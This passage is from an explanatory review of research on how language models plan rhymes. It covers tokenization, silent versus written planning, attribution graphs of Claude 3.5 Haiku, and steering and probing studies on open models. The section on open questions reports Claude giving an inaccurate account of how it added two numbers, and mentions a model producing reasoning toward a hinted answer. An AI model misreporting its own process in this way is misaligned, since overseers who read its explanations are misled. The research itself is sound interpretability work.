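# Written drafting and silent planning when language models write under rhyme, meter and meaning constraints

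## Rhyme, meter and meaning, and the two places a model can plan them

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, has learned from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. It writes from left to right, one word or piece of a word at a time. In rhyming verse, though, the tightest constraint falls on the last word of the line, and the words before it have to lead there. If the model doesn't plan for the ending before reaching it, there may be no word that both rhymes and makes sense.

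One couplet has become the reference case for this problem. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's lightweight model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that the model had prepared the rhyme before it began the second line, without writing any plan down. According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme at the end. A model can also plan in writing, by drafting trial lines and checking them before it answers.

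### One token at a time

Nearly all leading models are transformers, a type of neural network that *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains step by step. The model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original transformer of 2017). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from the vectors at earlier positions to each vector, giving more weight to the relevant ones. A small network then processes the result and adds its own output to the vector. These intermediate vectors are the model's hidden activations. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a selection step picks one.

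In a forward pass, the model runs its input through its stack of layers once to produce a new token. It then adds that token to the input and runs another pass, repeating until the text ends.

The model can attend only to earlier positions, so when it is working on "hunger", it cannot attend to "rabbit", which has not been written yet. But it can still use the vectors at earlier positions, and the vector at the end of the first line can hold information about more than the next word, "His". If that vector also holds information about rabbits, or about words that sound like "grab it", every position in the second line can use it.

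### Why tokens hide sound

The vocabulary of tokens is built from spelling. The University of Washington's *Tokenization* slides describe a common method, byte-pair encoding. It starts from single characters, merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a collection of text into a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words mostly end up as single tokens and rare ones as several. In the sample vocabulary from Columbia University's *COMS 4705* lecture notes, "undoubtedly" is a single token but "bestest" is not.

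A whole-word token reaches the model as, in effect, an entry number. The entry for "rabbit" contains neither the word's spelling nor its pronunciation, so the model has to learn how words sound indirectly, from evidence in its training text.

In *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, Liao and Shi (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's hidden activations whether two words rhyme. They left out rhyming pairs with the same last three letters so that spelling would not give the answer away. For Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the classifier was right about 80% of the time at its best layer, compared with about 50% for random numbers. Accuracy rose to 85% when they put slashes between the letters so that the model read each word letter by letter. For GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, the same change raised accuracy from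 66% to 79%. So the models do hold information about sound, but they represent it less clearly when they read words as ordinary tokens.

Token boundaries also cut across syllables. A speaker divides "musical" as mu-si-cal, but a tokenizer may divide it as mus-ical. Liao and Shi measure the mismatch as the share of gaps between letters where the two divisions differ, which here is three out of six, or 0.5. A simple predictor using Llama 3.1 8B's activations accounted for about 94% of the variation in syllable count on words whose tokens line up with their syllables, compared with about 79% on words with a mismatch above 0.25. *PhonologyBench* (2024), an earlier test of models' answers, similarly found higher accuracy on words that the tokenizer keeps whole than on words it splits.

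Tokenization is only part of the problem, however. When Liao and Shi asked models directly whether two words rhymed, the slashes did not reliably help, so models do not always use the information that a classifier can extract. Liao and Shi also worked almost entirely in English and did not test stress, which English verse depends on.

### What rhyme, meter and meaning demand

Liao and Shi define a perfect rhyme as two words that share the stressed vowel and every sound after it, regardless of spelling. "Night" therefore rhymes with "kite", although "cough" doesn't rhyme with "tough". A rhyme can also cross a word boundary, as in "grab it" and "rabbit", which match from the stressed *a* onward. A rhyme family is a set of words that all rhyme with one another, such as "light", "night" and "bright".

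Meter is the pattern that the syllables of a line make. In English this usually means how many there are and which of them carry stress. Both lines of the carrot couplet have ten syllables and four beats:

- he SAW a CAR-rot and HAD to GRAB it
- his HUN-ger was LIKE a STAR-ving RAB-bit

The fit is a little loose, because the second beat falls on the fourth syllable of the first line and the fifth of the second, but listeners accept it. Lines in classical Chinese regulated verse have five or seven characters, each one syllable. The form divides tones into two classes, level and oblique, and prescribes the class at most positions. The classes are based on medieval pronunciation, so speakers of modern Mandarin cannot always hear them. Chinese characters do not show tone, just as English spelling does not mark stress.

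Meaning is harder to define, but a line must at least follow from what came before it and do what the user asked. As Anthropic describes the couplet, the second line has to rhyme with "grab it" and also explain why he grabbed the carrot.

Rhyme, meter and meaning are each easy to satisfy alone. If the couplet ends on "wolf" instead of "rabbit", the line still makes sense, but it doesn't rhyme and is a syllable short. "Habit" keeps the rhyme and meter, but "starving habit" makes no sense. "His hunger was just like that of a starving rabbit" rhymes and makes sense, but it has thirteen syllables, three too many. Very few English words rhyme with "grab it", fewer still belong in a line about hunger and a carrot, and the word's stress must fall on the ninth syllable. A poet could make "habit" work by rewriting the words before it, but a model that answers directly can't revise those words once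 it reaches the end of the line.

### Silent planning and written drafting

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call planning implicit if the model represents the plan in its hidden activations, and explicit if it represents the plan in its output. Implicit planning is silent planning, in which the model prepares for a later word without writing out a plan. In verse, explicit planning is mostly written drafting, where the model writes candidate words, trial lines or checks as reasoning text before its final answer.

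The general name for such reasoning text is chain of thought. Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, define it as one operation that repeats:

$$f^{0}(x) = x, \qquad f^{k+1}(x) = f^{k}(x) \cdot \mathrm{TF}(f^{k}(x))$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, TF is the transformer, which returns one token for the text so far, and the dot means that the token is added to the end. The answer is the last part of the resulting sequence. A model writes its reasoning by the same rule as a poem, except that the reasoning tokens are working material between the prompt and the answer. Many current models have a thinking mode, in which they write this reasoning before they answer, and a non-thinking mode, in which they answer at once. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers train models to reason this way. Training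 rewards the final answer and shapes the reasoning text only indirectly, through its contribution to answers that score well.

Maar and colleagues divide planning for a word into two stages. In forward planning, the model forms representations at earlier positions that encode properties of a later goal token. In backward planning, it uses those representations to generate the tokens in between. For the couplet, forward planning would mean that the activations around the end of "grab it" already encode "rabbit", or at least its rhyme family. Backward planning would mean that this encoding helps to produce "like a starving", a phrase that makes an animal a natural guess for what comes next. Maar and colleagues count planning as successful when the early representation helps cause the goal token and the words in between make that token more likely.

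Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that evidence of planning must be causal. Reading a future word off a model's activations is not enough, though earlier researchers often treated it as evidence of planning. A model that printed 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on would be easy to predict many tokens ahead without planning anything. Hanna and Ameisen are just as strict about backward planning. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next anyway, so the "is" does not depend on a plan. The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" makes a better test because the next word has to be "a" or "an", and the choice depends on the word that follows, "accountant".

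The equivalent test for a couplet is to change the activations near the end of the first line and see whether the last word of the second line and the words before it change. The planning site is the token position and layer where changing the activations has this effect.

### What each route can do in principle

When a model plans silently, each token gets one forward pass through the same number of layers, whether the next word is "a" or the rhyme that the couplet depends on. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision, if it answers at once, can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve however long the input grows. With T steps of chain of thought, it can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T can. *The Expressive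 Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that chain of thought adds little when the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input's length, but adds a clear new ability when it grows in proportion to the length.

These theorems concern how problems scale, and a couplet is short, so they do not rule out a model finding "rabbit" in a single pass. Skeptics of machine planning raise a related objection, that a system which spends constant time on each token cannot be reasoning in any principled way. Maar and colleagues reply that rhyme and rhythm need only modest, heuristic planning, and they point out that fairly simple programs had already produced verse with some success.

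*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) reports that models can discover deeper silent strategies within one pass than earlier work had suggested, but that they remain far behind small transformers trained on a mix of easy and hard problems, which handled at least 15 steps almost perfectly. Finding a rhyme seems to take only a few steps: getting the sound, finding words that share it, and keeping those that suit the topic. Counting syllables and stresses across a whole line seems to take more, so silent planning would probably reach its limit sooner there.

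Silent planning also cannot revise words the model has already written. Once a model that answers without drafting first has written "His hunger was like a starving", it can only continue from there.

Silent planning is also limited because information in a transformer moves up the layers and forward along the text, but never from a later layer to an earlier one. Suppose the upper layers compute "rabbit" as the planned word at the end of the first line. At the next position, only layers higher still can use that result. It can reach the lower layers only through a written token. If the model writes "rabbit" in its reasoning text, the word enters at the bottom layer, and every layer can process it. Korbak and colleagues therefore describe chain of thought as a form of working memory that any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps has to pass through.

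Written drafting therefore eases all of these limits. A model can list rhymes for "grab it", try a line that ends in "habit", reject it because it makes no sense, and write another. It can also spell a word out syllable by syllable, which recovers some of the information the tokenizer hid. This helps only if the model can tell a good draft from a bad one, and the model that checks the draft is often the one that wrote it, so it still judges sound unreliably.

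Every token of a draft comes from a forward pass, so a model that plans rhymes badly in silence will also draft them badly, at least on each single attempt. Drafting helps by giving the model more attempts and a record of earlier ones. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) suggests that a model reasoning in writing may settle little in advance. Predictors that read its hidden activations had the right token among their top five guesses more than half the time for the next two steps, and longer foresight appeared only in tasks with a very regular structure. These figures come from reasoning problems and do not carry over to verse, where the place of the rhyme is known ahead of time, but they do count against the idea that a draft merely copies out a finished plan.

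Some designs fall between the two routes. Xu and Sato analyze "latent thought", in which a model feeds its hidden activations back into itself for further rounds of computation without writing any tokens. Such a model could plan silently for much longer than one forward pass allows. The Gemma, Llama and Qwen models in Maar and colleagues' rhyme experiments do not work this way.

### Two open questions

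A model can reread and replace a written draft, but drafting does not necessarily improve the poem. Does a model satisfy rhyme, meter and meaning better when it drafts in writing than when it answers at once? The answer may differ by constraint, since a model that concentrates on finding rhymes could neglect meaning.

The other question is whether models describe their own composing correctly. Reasoning text can look like a record of how a poem was written, and a user can also ask the model how it wrote one. Such an account is faithful if it matches the process that produced the output. Anthropic found that when Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out steps, one internal path estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out its last digit. But when asked how it got 95, Claude describes the standard method of carrying the one. A model could misdescribe how it wrote a couplet in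 the same way, for instance by reporting that it looked for a rhyme at the end of the line when it had chosen the rhyme earlier.

Two largely separate bodies of work provide evidence on these questions. Studies that examine models' activations have mostly used short couplets, written without reasoning text by small and mid-sized models (1 to 32 billion parameters in Maar and colleagues' study). Evidence on written reasoning comes mainly from benchmarks, which score the finished poem without examining activations.

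## How Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before writing the line

A model could arrive at "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" by improvising, writing word by word and looking for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. At that point, some of its activations would favor words that sound like "grab it", others would favor words that suit the hunger and the carrot, and the model would choose "rabbit" because both favored it. Or the model could plan, preparing possible endings before it starts the line and then writing toward one of them. The finished couplet would look the same either way, so Lindsey and colleagues had to examine what Claude 3.5 Haiku computes at each token to find out which had happened.

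### Features and the cross-layer transcoder

A model's neurons are the individual units of the small network in each layer. Most of them respond to many unrelated things, probably because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore look for features instead of studying single neurons. Features are directions in the model's activations that each stand for one recognizable concept.

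Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper on methods, find features by training a second network, which they call a cross-layer transcoder. It learns to reproduce what the small network in each layer adds to the vector, but it builds that output from features instead of neurons:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

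Here $x^{\ell}$ is the model's own vector at layer $\ell$, and $a^{\ell}$ lists how active each of that layer's features is. The two $W$ terms are tables of learned weights, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the transcoder's estimate of the small network's output at layer $\ell$. It sums contributions from features in that layer and every earlier one, which is why the transcoder is called "cross-layer". Training reduces the squared error of the estimate and also penalizes active features, so only about a hundred are active at any token. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

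Researchers label a feature after finding it, by reading passages of text in which it is active. One feature in the poem study is active on the word "green" in many contexts, even where the word is misspelled, so they call it the "green" feature.

### Attribution graphs

A model that runs on the transcoder's estimates alone diverges from the original, because errors build up from layer to layer. For a small 18-layer test model, the version using the largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts, from which Ameisen and colleagues had removed the easy cases. To study a single prompt, they correct for these errors by adding error terms equal to the difference between the real outputs and the estimates. They also copy the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, from the original run. The corrected model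 gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though possibly by a different mechanism.

From the replica they draw an attribution graph, a map of what contributed to one chosen output token. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The link from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

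which is the activity of the source multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target. The links into a feature add up to its total input, so a researcher can start from "rabbit" and follow the largest contributions back toward the first line. Even a short prompt can give millions of links. Pruning typically removes about nine nodes in ten, at a cost of about 20% of the behavior that the graph explains, and researchers then group similar features by hand.

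The graph describes the replica, so what it suggests about Claude is still a hypothesis. Lindsey and colleagues test it by steering the real model. They suppress a group of features by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal activity, or inject a feature that was not active, and then see what Claude writes. They settled the labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they could not adjust either to fit the results.

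### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

Lindsey and colleagues had Claude write the second line by taking the most likely token at each step, then traced the graph back from "rabbit". Important parts of the graph were on the newline token, the line break after "grab it". At that position the model has read the whole first line but has not started writing the second.

At the end of the first line, features active on "it" activate features for rhymes in "eet", "it" and "et". These in turn activate features for particular words at the newline, among them "rabbit" and "habit". Six words later, after the model has written "starving", the word features from the newline feed into features that promote "rabbit" as an output, which raises its probability.

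The "eet/it/et" group is much looser than a true rhyme for "grab it", but the full graph also contains features for earlier sounds, including a group for words with the "ab" of "grab". So the model seems to assemble the rhyme from partial matches. One feature near the output makes "rabbit" less likely and the fragments "ra" and "bit" more likely. Lindsey and colleagues often see such features and suspect, but are not sure, that these features regulate the model's confidence.

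To test the path, the researchers steered the model at the newline by suppressing the planned words and rhyme sounds and by injecting others. They then measured the probability of each possible last word and found that these changes strongly affected which word the model would write at the end of the line.

They then steered the model at different tokens, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting the "green" feature from a different poem. The last word changed only when they did this at the newline. If injecting "green" merely activated the concept of the color, it should also have worked a few words earlier, in the middle of the first line. If the model used these features to pick a rhyme at the last moment, steering should have worked at the end of the second line. The newline is therefore the planning site for this couplet. Other features, such as those that promote "rabbit" as an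 output, act at the end of the second line, but they get part of their input from the newline.

Line breaks may be a convenient place to store information more generally. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model stored important information on line breaks and punctuation in several other tasks. For example, features that represent the harm in a user's request are often active on the line break after it.

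### The words in between

The stored word "rabbit" influenced earlier words in the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" as well as the ending. Lindsey and colleagues drew a second graph, this time for the word "like", and found that the same "rabbit" features on the newline contributed to it. Those features promoted a group of comparison features, which are active just before phrases such as "like a". When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed its wording at this point to suit "habit" instead.

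The researchers also had the model rewrite the whole second line under each intervention, 500 times per experiment, and it restructured the line to reach the new ending. Lojcs, a forum user, quotes a press account with an example of each kind of intervention. With "rabbit" removed, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", and with "green" in its place, it wrote "freeing it from the garden's green".

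The "rabbit" line compares the man's hunger to a starving rabbit, while the "habit" line calls his hunger a habit without a comparison, which requires a different verb phrase. Because the model had "habit" as its planned ending from the start, it could build a sentence that fits the word.

The "green" line reads well enough, but it doesn't rhyme with "grab it", and the model didn't restore the rhyme once "green" was in place. This suggests that the model handles rhyme mainly when it prepares the candidates, and much less as it writes the line, although a strong enough intervention might also override a later check.

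### Twenty-five more poems

Lindsey and colleagues repeated the injection on a random sample of 25 poems, with "rabbit" and "green" as the planned words. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. Neither word suits most of these poems or rhymes with their first lines, so the model would rarely have chosen it unprompted. With so few poems the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower, but it is clearly far above chance. They print four examples of success:

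| First line | With "rabbit" injected | With "green" injected | No intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The silver moon casts its gentle light, | Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit. | Upon the meadow's verdant green. | Illuminating the peaceful night |
| The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall, | Soft and slow like a timid hare. | And all the world is wet and green. | Nature's symphony, enchanting us all |
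| Boxes of books, a reader's delight, | Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit. | Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green. | Stacked to the ceiling, a bibliophile's might |
| There once was a bot named Claude, | Who loved to chat like a rabbit. | who tried to be helpful and green. | Whose responses were never flawed |

One of the lines that was counted as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which leaves some doubt about how strictly successes were judged. The injected feature may represent the animal as much as the word. That would matter for a rhyme, because "hare" and "rabbit" have similar meanings but sound different.

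The model often uses the same phrases to reach the injected words. Three of the four "rabbit" lines introduce the word with "like a", the same phrase that the "rabbit" features promoted in the carrot couplet, and three of the "green" lines end with "and green". The model is writing toward the injected word, but often by adding an easy phrase that would fit almost any sentence. The results vary in quality, from "wet and green", which suits a rainy landscape, to "helpful and green", which is grammatical but close to nonsense.

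Meter holds up less well in some of the lines. The moonlight line has nine syllables when the model writes it on its own and thirteen when it has to end in "rabbit", and the line about books goes from eleven to fifteen. The other two "rabbit" lines have eight syllables each and fit their poems. Four hand-picked examples can't establish a pattern, but they show that planning the last word does not ensure a line of the right length. Lindsey and colleagues studied how the model plans the ending but did not look for a plan of the syllables or stresses before it.

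### Why this counts as planning

Most of this evidence could also fit improvisation. Even to improvise a rhyme, the model needs the sound that the next line has to match. It might store only that sound at the newline and look it up when it reaches the last word. This would explain why suppressing the rhyme features at the newline changes the ending.

The sound of "grab it" alone would not explain the results for "like", because it gives no reason to prefer a comparison over any other phrase. The word "rabbit" does, and the features that affected "like" represented that word. Suppressing them changed the wording several words before the rhyme was due, which would not happen if the model picked its rhyme at the last moment.

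The "rabbit" features also meet the strict requirement in *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* that a single representation must help cause both the planned word and the earlier words that lead up to it. They contribute to "rabbit" at the end of the line (forward planning) and, through the comparison features, to "like" in the middle (backward planning).

Lindsey and colleagues add that the model does more than predict its own next words. It holds at least two possible endings at once, and steering it toward either one changes what it writes. Saying that the model "chooses" a rhyme early may therefore be slightly too strong. The evidence fits a short list with one leading candidate, which becomes increasingly hard to replace as the model writes the line. Lindsey and colleagues saw the model work backward in a similar way when it was given a hint about the answer to a math problem and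 produced reasoning that led to that answer.

The suppression experiments are stronger evidence of planning than the injections. An injection shows that the model can write toward a word researchers supply, but not that it normally supplies one itself. Injections can also be unnaturally strong. An experiment on synonyms and antonyms in the same paper needed six times the normal activation. Suppressing "rabbit" removes something the model had prepared by itself, and the line changed as a result. Anthropic also says the team set out to show that the model did not plan, so they had no obvious reason to favor this result.

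### How far the finding reaches

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the other half, the transcoder may have no feature for the planned word, or the model may sometimes improvise, and they can't tell which. The 70% success rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because the model could follow an injected word even in a poem where it would otherwise have no plan.

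The carrot couplet is also a selected case. Attribution graphs gave the team satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their examples as proof that a mechanism exists in a particular context, and don't claim to know how often the model uses it. They say even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model computes.

Attention is one of the missing parts. The replica copies its attention patterns from the original run, so the graph can trace information from the newline to the end of the second line but cannot show why the model attended to the newline. This gap is considerable because the model stores the plan at one position and uses it at another.

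The transcoder can also misrepresent the steps. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, tests the method on a toy model whose true workings are known. The transcoder could match the toy model's behavior while replacing a long chain of steps with several short parallel chains, and the usual penalty on active features encouraged this. The critique reports preliminary signs of the same problem in real language models. If the problem affects the poem study, the order of steps from "it" to rhyme sounds to candidate words is the part most likely to be wrong. The steering results are less likely to be affected because they come from what Claude wrote.

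The method is also slow. Anthropic says a person needs a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words, and that the method would have to improve before anyone could apply it to the thousands of words a model may write in thinking mode.

Finally, all of these experiments were done on one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. Anthropic has not published its weights, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on it. Maar and colleagues, who describe the study as qualitative, therefore used simpler tools to look for the same behavior in open models.

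## Whether open models also plan their rhymes silently

Google, Meta and Alibaba publish the weights of their Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, so anyone with suitable hardware can inspect the models and change their activations as they write. Four studies published in 2026 used such models to look for the planning that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Two of the studies reach conclusions that seem to conflict. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "a universal mechanism" and report it in models with as few as one billion parameters, while Hanna and Ameisen conclude that even the larger models they tested seldom plan far ahead when they complete a couplet.

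The two teams tested some of the same models, so differences between models can't account for all of their disagreement. Much of it comes from differences in what each team measured and how strong a conclusion each drew from a positive result.

### Probing, steering and activation patching

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from a model's activations. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used linear probes, which have the form

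$$f(\mathbf{h}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b})$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the model's vector at one layer and one token, $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are learned weights, and softmax turns the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. If a probe given only the activations at the newline after the first line can predict the last word of the second line, those activations contain information about that word.

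However, the model may never use that information. At the newline it attends to the words of the first line, so its vector there could encode the sound of the rhyme word even if no later step uses it.

Hanna and Ameisen found that a probe can predict a word the model will write later from activations that have little effect on that word. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. For Llama 3 8B (8 billion parameters), a probe on the prompt's last token predicted the animal fairly well, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then replaced all the activations at that token with activations from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to the other animal in fewer than 10% of cases.

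Steering tests whether a change in the activations causes a change in the text. Lindsey and colleagues steered with features, which requires a transcoder, and training one takes days of computing even for a modest model. Maar and colleagues use a simpler method. They run the model on many first lines from two rhyme families, $s$ and $t$, average the vectors at the same token and layer for each family, and subtract one average from the other:

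$$\mathbf{d} = \mathbf{m}_t - \mathbf{m}_s, \qquad \mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + \alpha\, \mathbf{d}$$

Here $\mathbf{m}_s$ and $\mathbf{m}_t$ are the two averages, $\mathbf{d}$ is the steering vector, $\mathbf{h}$ is the model's vector at that token and layer in a new run, and $\alpha$ sets the strength, which Maar and colleagues fix at 1.5. Suppose $s$ contains lines that rhyme with "sick" and $t$ contains lines that rhyme with "pain". Subtracting the averages cancels what the two sets share and leaves mostly the difference in rhyme. The researchers then add the vector at a single token of a new line that rhymes with "sick". If the model then ends its second line with "rain", activations at that token can set the rhyme.

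A steering vector, like the features that Lindsey and colleagues injected, can push a model into a state it would not reach by itself. If the lines in one rhyme family tend to share a subject, the average can also encode that subject along with the sound.

Activation patching doesn't require choosing a strength. Ma and Rui run a model on a line that ends "a sudden sense of fear" and save its vector at one token and layer. They then run the model on the same line with "fright" in place of "fear", and insert the saved vector at the matching token and layer. If the model's next line now rhymes with "fear", the model uses something at that position to set its rhyme. As a check, they also insert a vector of zeros and a vector from a sentence about the weather, and each produces the new rhyme rarely, if at all.

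A successful patch does not prove planning, because replacing the vector for "fright" with the one for "fear" in the earliest layers has much the same effect as editing the word in the prompt. The model will then rhyme with "fear" whether it plans the line or improvises, so only the words leading up to the rhyme can show whether it planned.

### Changing the rhyme from the end of the first line

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. For all but one, they tested both the base version, trained only to continue text, and the instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each of 10 rhyme families. The researchers computed the steering vectors from 85 of the lines in each family and kept the other 20 for testing. Each model completed every test line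 50 times without steering and 50 times while steered toward another rhyme family. The computing cost $600 to $800, according to their report on Manifund, a research funding website.

Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. In most of them, steered lines ended in the new rhyme family about as often as unsteered lines ended in the original one. The clear exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhymed least often without steering. Larger models generally rhymed more reliably than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models more reliably than base models.

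The vector is unlikely to have worked by swapping a final token shared by a rhyme family instead of a sound, because the tokenizers keep between 51% and 72% of the rhyming words as single tokens. The results also barely changed when Maar and colleagues kept only the test lines whose last word was a single token in every model.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, repeated the experiment on three models with mixed results. Steering cut the rhyme rate of Llama 3.2 3B from 60% to 30% but made Gemma 2 2B rhyme more often. Jacopin also found that the vectors differ greatly in length between models, so the same multiplier may not steer each model equally strongly, which makes rankings of the models less certain. But Jacopin always steered at a layer four-fifths of the way up the model, while Maar and colleagues searched for the best layer in each model and found it lower down for the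 last word, so the repeat may have missed the layer where steering works best.

Hanna and Ameisen studied only Qwen3 models. They had the 32B model write first lines on 43 topics, which gave 985 lines, and had models from 0.6B to 32B write a second line for each in non-thinking mode. They used a pronouncing dictionary to compare the last words of the two lines. After "Whispers of dread in the quietest breath", the 14B model wrote "A shadow that creeps through the darkness of death", while the 8B model ended on "tread", which has the same vowel as "breath" but is not a perfect rhyme. The 14B model produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time and matched at least the vowel about 80%.

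Hanna and Ameisen used transcoder features to steer models with up to 14B parameters. At the end of the first line, they set the features for the original rhyme to a negative multiple of their activity and added features for a rhyme from another couplet at seven times their usual strength. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is a large effect, since even the 14B model rhymes only 60% of the time without steering. Hanna and Ameisen count it as forward planning.

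The two teams agree that activations at the end of the first line help determine a rhyme several words later, at least in models that rhyme reasonably well. But a model that only stores which sound to match would give the same result.

### Whether the line leads up to the rhyme

Maar and colleagues test for backward planning by removing the first line and the last word of the second, then having the model fill in that word again. For example, one model followed a line ending in "brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When the model is given only "And stood for years, enduring every", it has no rhyme to match. If it still chooses "trick" or another word in its rhyme family more often than chance, the preceding words must favor that rhyme. The researchers estimate chance from the average frequency of the other rhyme families.

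All the models scored above chance, and they did about as well on steered lines, where the target was the new rhyme. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it toward "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The word "golden" makes "light" easy to guess even without seeing the first line.

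The unsteered result alone would be weak evidence of planning, because subject matter could produce it. After a first line that ends in "night", the second line is likely to be about stars and lamps, and such a line often ends in "light" whether or not the model planned the rhyme. The steered result is harder to explain this way, because the first line stays the same while the target rhyme changes. The steering vector may still have carried some subject matter, although Maar and colleagues replaced sets of training lines in which too many ended on the same word.

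Hanna and Ameisen use a harder test of whether the model adapts its line to the new rhyme. They keep the first line and continue steering toward the new rhyme while the model finishes two versions of the second line, one it began under steering and one it began without. The model should have reached the new rhyme more often from the steered version if it had adapted that version to the rhyme, but it did not. When they stopped steering and gave the model the steered version, it still returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

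Given the unfinished lines it had written without steering, the model found the original rhyme almost every time. Hanna and Ameisen had kept only couplets that the model rhymed successfully, which inflates this figure and weakens it as evidence that the lines led up to their rhymes. Steering also changed the words before the rhyme, and in the 8B and 14B models it changed them more than random variation would, but the new words did not make the new rhyme measurably easier to find. Hanna and Ameisen therefore report a lack of *strong* backward planning, and note that results for the larger models lean slightly toward it.

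A line can pass Maar and colleagues' test and fail Hanna and Ameisen's. "Soaring above bathed in a golden" leads to "light" even without the first line, so Maar and colleagues count it as backward planning. But a model steered toward "-ight" could also finish "Soaring above where true joy will" with "ignite". The rewritten words would then give little extra advantage, and Hanna and Ameisen would find no difference. Maar and colleagues also require only a rate above chance, which a modest influence on the last few words can produce.

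Their steering methods differ too. Hanna and Ameisen select rhyme features with a rule that they say misses a fair number of them. A steering vector averaged over whole activations does not depend on a list of features, so it may shift the model's plan more completely.

Both teams found that much of the influence arrives late in the line. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced it to two attention heads, units within a layer that each have their own pattern of attending to earlier tokens. These two attend to the end of the first line from every position in the second, but usually matter only near the end of the second line. Copying only these heads' outputs from a steered run into an unsteered one recovered 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the model's preference between two continuations. That range comes from four couplets, and nobody has shown that other models rely on so few heads.

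In the larger Qwen3 models, Hanna and Ameisen found features that become active a few tokens before a line ends. These features make the model attend to the end of the first line and carry its rhyme sound forward. Boosting them early in a line made most models rhyme more than two tokens too soon and sometimes keep rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Suppressing them made the larger models rhyme less than 20% of the time on couplets they had always rhymed before.

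A mechanism like this still allows planning over a short phrase. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active in Qwen3 14B before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen activated features for particular words while models continued unrhymed children's stories, and the models sometimes built a phrase around the word, such as "had a recurring dream". Only about 10% of the 14B model's outputs contained the word, made sense and adapted the preceding phrase to fit it. The planning here covers two or three words and does not shape the whole line.

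The rhyme can also affect words earlier in the line. In one couplet from Gemma 3 27B, steering the model from an "-ee" rhyme to "-ight" changed the most likely word after the opening "Now" from "it" to "all". Still, the strongest evidence in these models concerns the words shortly before the rhyme, and the tests do not show that the models usually design the line around it.

### The rhyme word or the newline

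Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhymes at the newline, but most open models seem to store the information for the rhyme at the last word of the first line. Of the models Maar and colleagues tested, only Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B responded strongly to steering at the newline.

Ma and Rui studied this difference in 14 models, including Llama 3.1 70B, the largest in any of the four studies. Maar's team had also planned to run a 70B Llama model, according to their Manifund page, but their published results cover models only up to 32B. Ma and Rui trained probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on another 200. Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied the first lines, and each model wrote its own second lines.

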